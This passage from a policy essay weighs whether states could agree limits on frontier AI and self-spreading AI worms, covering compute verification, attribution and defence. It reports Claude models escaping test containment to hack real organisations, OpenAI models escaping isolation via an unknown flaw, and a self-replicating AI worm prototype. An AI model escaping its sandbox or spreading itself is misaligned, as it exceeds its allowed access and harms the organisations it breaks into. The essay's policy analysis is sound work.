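The third method resembles auditing a company's accounts. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days. The operator declares that it used 700,000 to train one model and 300,000 to answer customers' questions. Inspectors repeat small samples of the training and find that the whole run should have needed only 500,000. The missing 200,000 chip-days equal 2,000 chips working in secret for the whole period, and the operator has to explain them.

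Several methods together could catch a cheat that each would probably miss. The disarmament deal in the earlier example held only if the other side had at least a 37 percent chance of detecting cheating. If each of the six methods had a 10 percent chance and they failed independently, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. The three that rely on people would give only 27 percent. The true figure would be lower if a government defeated several methods at once, which it could do, for example, by moving the work to a secret site with loyal staff.

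These methods might also ease the trade-off between transparency and security that makes arms control rare. Baker and colleagues want the checks to be confidential, so that inspectors could learn whether a model passed an agreed test without getting a copy of the model. The sensor used to distinguish banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones worked similarly.

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the chip features, cable devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something. So verification is a weaker excuse for refusing limits on frontier training than it was for refusing a ban on worms, but a government that cited it in 2026 would be pointing to a real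 problem.

Where companies build data centres could also affect how easily inspectors can check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computers, because inspectors cannot learn much from a building's power use if something else in it also draws a lot of power. It also recommends keeping the chips off sensitive military sites, where an inspection could expose other secrets. The second recommendation may be hard to follow if armed forces come to depend on the models. They may have good security reasons for wanting a data centre on a military site, but putting it there would also keep inspectors out.

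Inspectors may be able to prove that a model stayed below a limit on computing power, but somebody still has to show that models below the limit are safe, which sensors can't measure. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, a state could obey the rule and still build one.

This system does not cover small models. The methods in the RAND paper cover work that uses thousands of chips for several months, while the Toronto prototype used a model that runs on one chip. Anyone may already have a copy of an open-weight model, and inspectors cannot find every copy, just as they could not find every copy of a worm. A limit on training large models might delay better small ones, since small models tend to gain abilities that larger ones had earlier, but it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

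### An outbreak without an author

Investigators traced WannaCry partly by comparing its code with that of earlier attacks. An AI worm that writes a new attack for each computer would leave less of its maker's own work to compare, and its model could be one that anyone can download. But someone still has to write the program around the model, and that program may reveal who they are. The Toronto prototype also left consistent traces, such as unusual network connections and the same stolen passwords used on many machines. These would help defenders notice an outbreak, but not necessarily find out who started it.

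An outbreak might also have no human author. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had reached the open internet during tests of their hacking ability and broken into three real organisations. One model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Anthropic described this as a failure of containment. In another case, OpenAI's models had gone further, using a previously unknown flaw to escape from isolation.

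These were not worms, and in the Claude cases the developer discovered what had happened and published it. But if the same accident happened in a foreign ministry's network during a military crisis, the victim would see a skilled intruder using an American model and would have good reason to suspect the American government. The victim would have trouble telling whether a denial from Washington was true, because governments also deny intrusions they are responsible for.

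Attribution is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle to a rule on self-spreading AI than it was to a rule on worms. Attribution is mainly a problem for a rule that punishes a state for intending to release something. A treaty could instead hold states responsible for accidents that their developers' precautions should have prevented. Inspectors could check those precautions beforehand at the largest developers, but they could not check someone experimenting with an open-weight model at home.

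### A few developers and millions of machines

Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models. These companies should be easier to supervise than the many operators of essential services that the EU's network security rules cover. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could make a developer withdraw a finished model.

Some developers have also asked for shared limits. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* warns that people could lose control of AI if it reaches recursive self-improvement, the point at which a system can design and build its own successor. At the time, Claude already wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's own software. Anthropic wants the world to keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself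 faster than expected*. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, explains that the company would support a coordinated international pause under certain conditions.

Coordination matters to a company in this position because stopping alone would lose it customers and researchers to rivals. A shared limit removes that disadvantage, and may help a company that is ahead by making it harder for others to catch up. Microsoft's digital Geneva Convention would have bound only governments, whereas a pause in AI development would stop Anthropic's main work. Anthropic's support for a pause is therefore somewhat better evidence than Microsoft's proposal that private firms need not obstruct binding rules, although governments may never meet Anthropic's conditions.

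Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists appear to have dissuaded the US Congress from regulating by arguing that strict safety rules would cause America to lose its lead to China. They also found that leading AI companies had sometimes fallen short of their own safety commitments. The security firms that fought the export controls on intrusion software complained mostly about the effects on their daily work. AI lobbyists instead appealed to the government's interest in staying ahead, which suggests they expected this to persuade legislators more than the cost to their companies would. If so, the effects of private ownership and state interest are hard to separate, because companies have the most influence where the government already shares their goals.

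The situation changes once small models can spread because, as Guan and colleagues point out, no single company controls the model, the hardware or the attack software. A developer can make its online service refuse to help hackers, but that has no effect on a model running on a stolen computer. The developer also cannot switch off copies on other people's televisions. Governments would have to reach the owners of millions of devices, as with WannaCry, and those owners might not know that their devices can run an AI model.

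Companies that train open-weight models still decide whether to publish the files, and that decision affects everyone. States could require tests before publication. Such a rule would burden researchers and small businesses that rely on free models, and any country that refused to join could publish a model that people everywhere would download. A promise by governments not to release self-spreading AI themselves would avoid these problems, just as a promise about worms would have.

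### How much harm do experts expect?

No AI incident is known to have killed large numbers of people. If governments negotiate only after many deaths, they have no more reason to limit frontier AI now than they had to limit worms in 1999. But most officials feared nothing worse from a worm than damage to infrastructure, while some leading AI researchers compare the danger of AI to that of nuclear war.

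Experts disagree about this, and surveys of them are hard to interpret. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was 5 percent when respondents were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Another group was asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 percent, even though losing control is only one of the ways it could happen. The answers evidently depended on the wording, so neither figure is a measurement of the risk. Many respondents probably had no firm estimate before the survey, and being good at building AI does not make a person good at forecasting what society will do with it. The survey also predates today's models.

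This uncertainty strongly affects whether a treaty looks worthwhile. Suppose an AI disaster would cost 10 trillion dollars. An official who puts the chance at one in 1,000 per year expects a loss of 10 billion dollars a year, ten times the average yearly loss from one attack like NotPetya per decade. An official who puts it at one in 100,000 expects a loss of 100 million dollars a year, a tenth of the NotPetya figure. Both can accept the same facts about today's models, yet the first would give up a good deal for a treaty that worked, while the second would pay the problem little attention.

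The low-harm explanation is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for worms, but only for governments that take the higher estimates seriously. The bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space show that states can act before anyone gets hurt, though they gave up little in those cases. Baker and colleagues think a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or a convincing experiment could change governments' minds quickly. They point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the two superpowers came close to nuclear war. A near miss with AI would have to be as easy to understand as that one. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests were real and public, but they did too little damage to frighten many people.

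### Closing one hole

Engineers stop an ordinary worm by fixing the flaw it exploits. Suppose a company has 100 computers, of which 40 have the same unpatched software flaw, 35 have a weak password and 25 run a badly configured program. Patching the 40 computers stops a worm that can exploit only the software flaw. A worm that can work out an attack for each computer could still get into the other 60, so the company would have to find and fix all three kinds of problem while the worm searched for more.

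*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems, and the history of worms gives this some support. In 1988, the Morris worm already had several ways into a computer and could guess passwords. But its programmer had to think of each method beforehand, while the Toronto prototype took new ones from warnings published after its model was trained. Owners often take months to install updates. A fix for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya used had been available for about two months when WannaCry, the first of the two, struck.

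Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejects Anthropic's conclusions altogether. Nolan quotes his objections that the company's own testing software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He is right that it doesn't show how many devices that require a login a small model would get into. His objection to the instructions is weaker, at least for states, because a government that released an AI worm would also tell it to spread. That objection matters more for the fear that a model might start spreading without being told to.

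The tests also give defenders some hope. The Toronto prototype took about five days to reach half of a small, unprotected network because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for every computer it attacked. Slammer, by contrast, spread around the world in minutes. Guan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as models and chips improve, but for now an incident response team would have days to act. The team could also slow the worm by dividing the network so that each computer can reach only a few others, and by checking every access request, even those from inside the network.

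AI can help with the repairs too. In January 2026 Anthropic described work with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do. In June Anthropic published a study of how much AI speeds up attacks that use publicly known flaws which only some owners have repaired. The same model can help attackers or defenders with this kind of work. Defenders have the advantage of being able to examine their own systems at leisure, but someone must then install and test every repair, which can mean switching off a hospital's equipment or a power station's controls.

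Quick repair may once have made a treaty look unnecessary, but governments have less reason to rely on it for AI that can adapt. An outbreak would probably grow more slowly than earlier ones but last longer. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm built on small models to take days to double. If it doubled every three days without interruption, it would grow from one infected device to a million in about two months. A company with a good security team would probably notice well before then. But hardly anyone monitors a cheap TV box, and the worm could spread from such devices back to networks that engineers had already cleaned.
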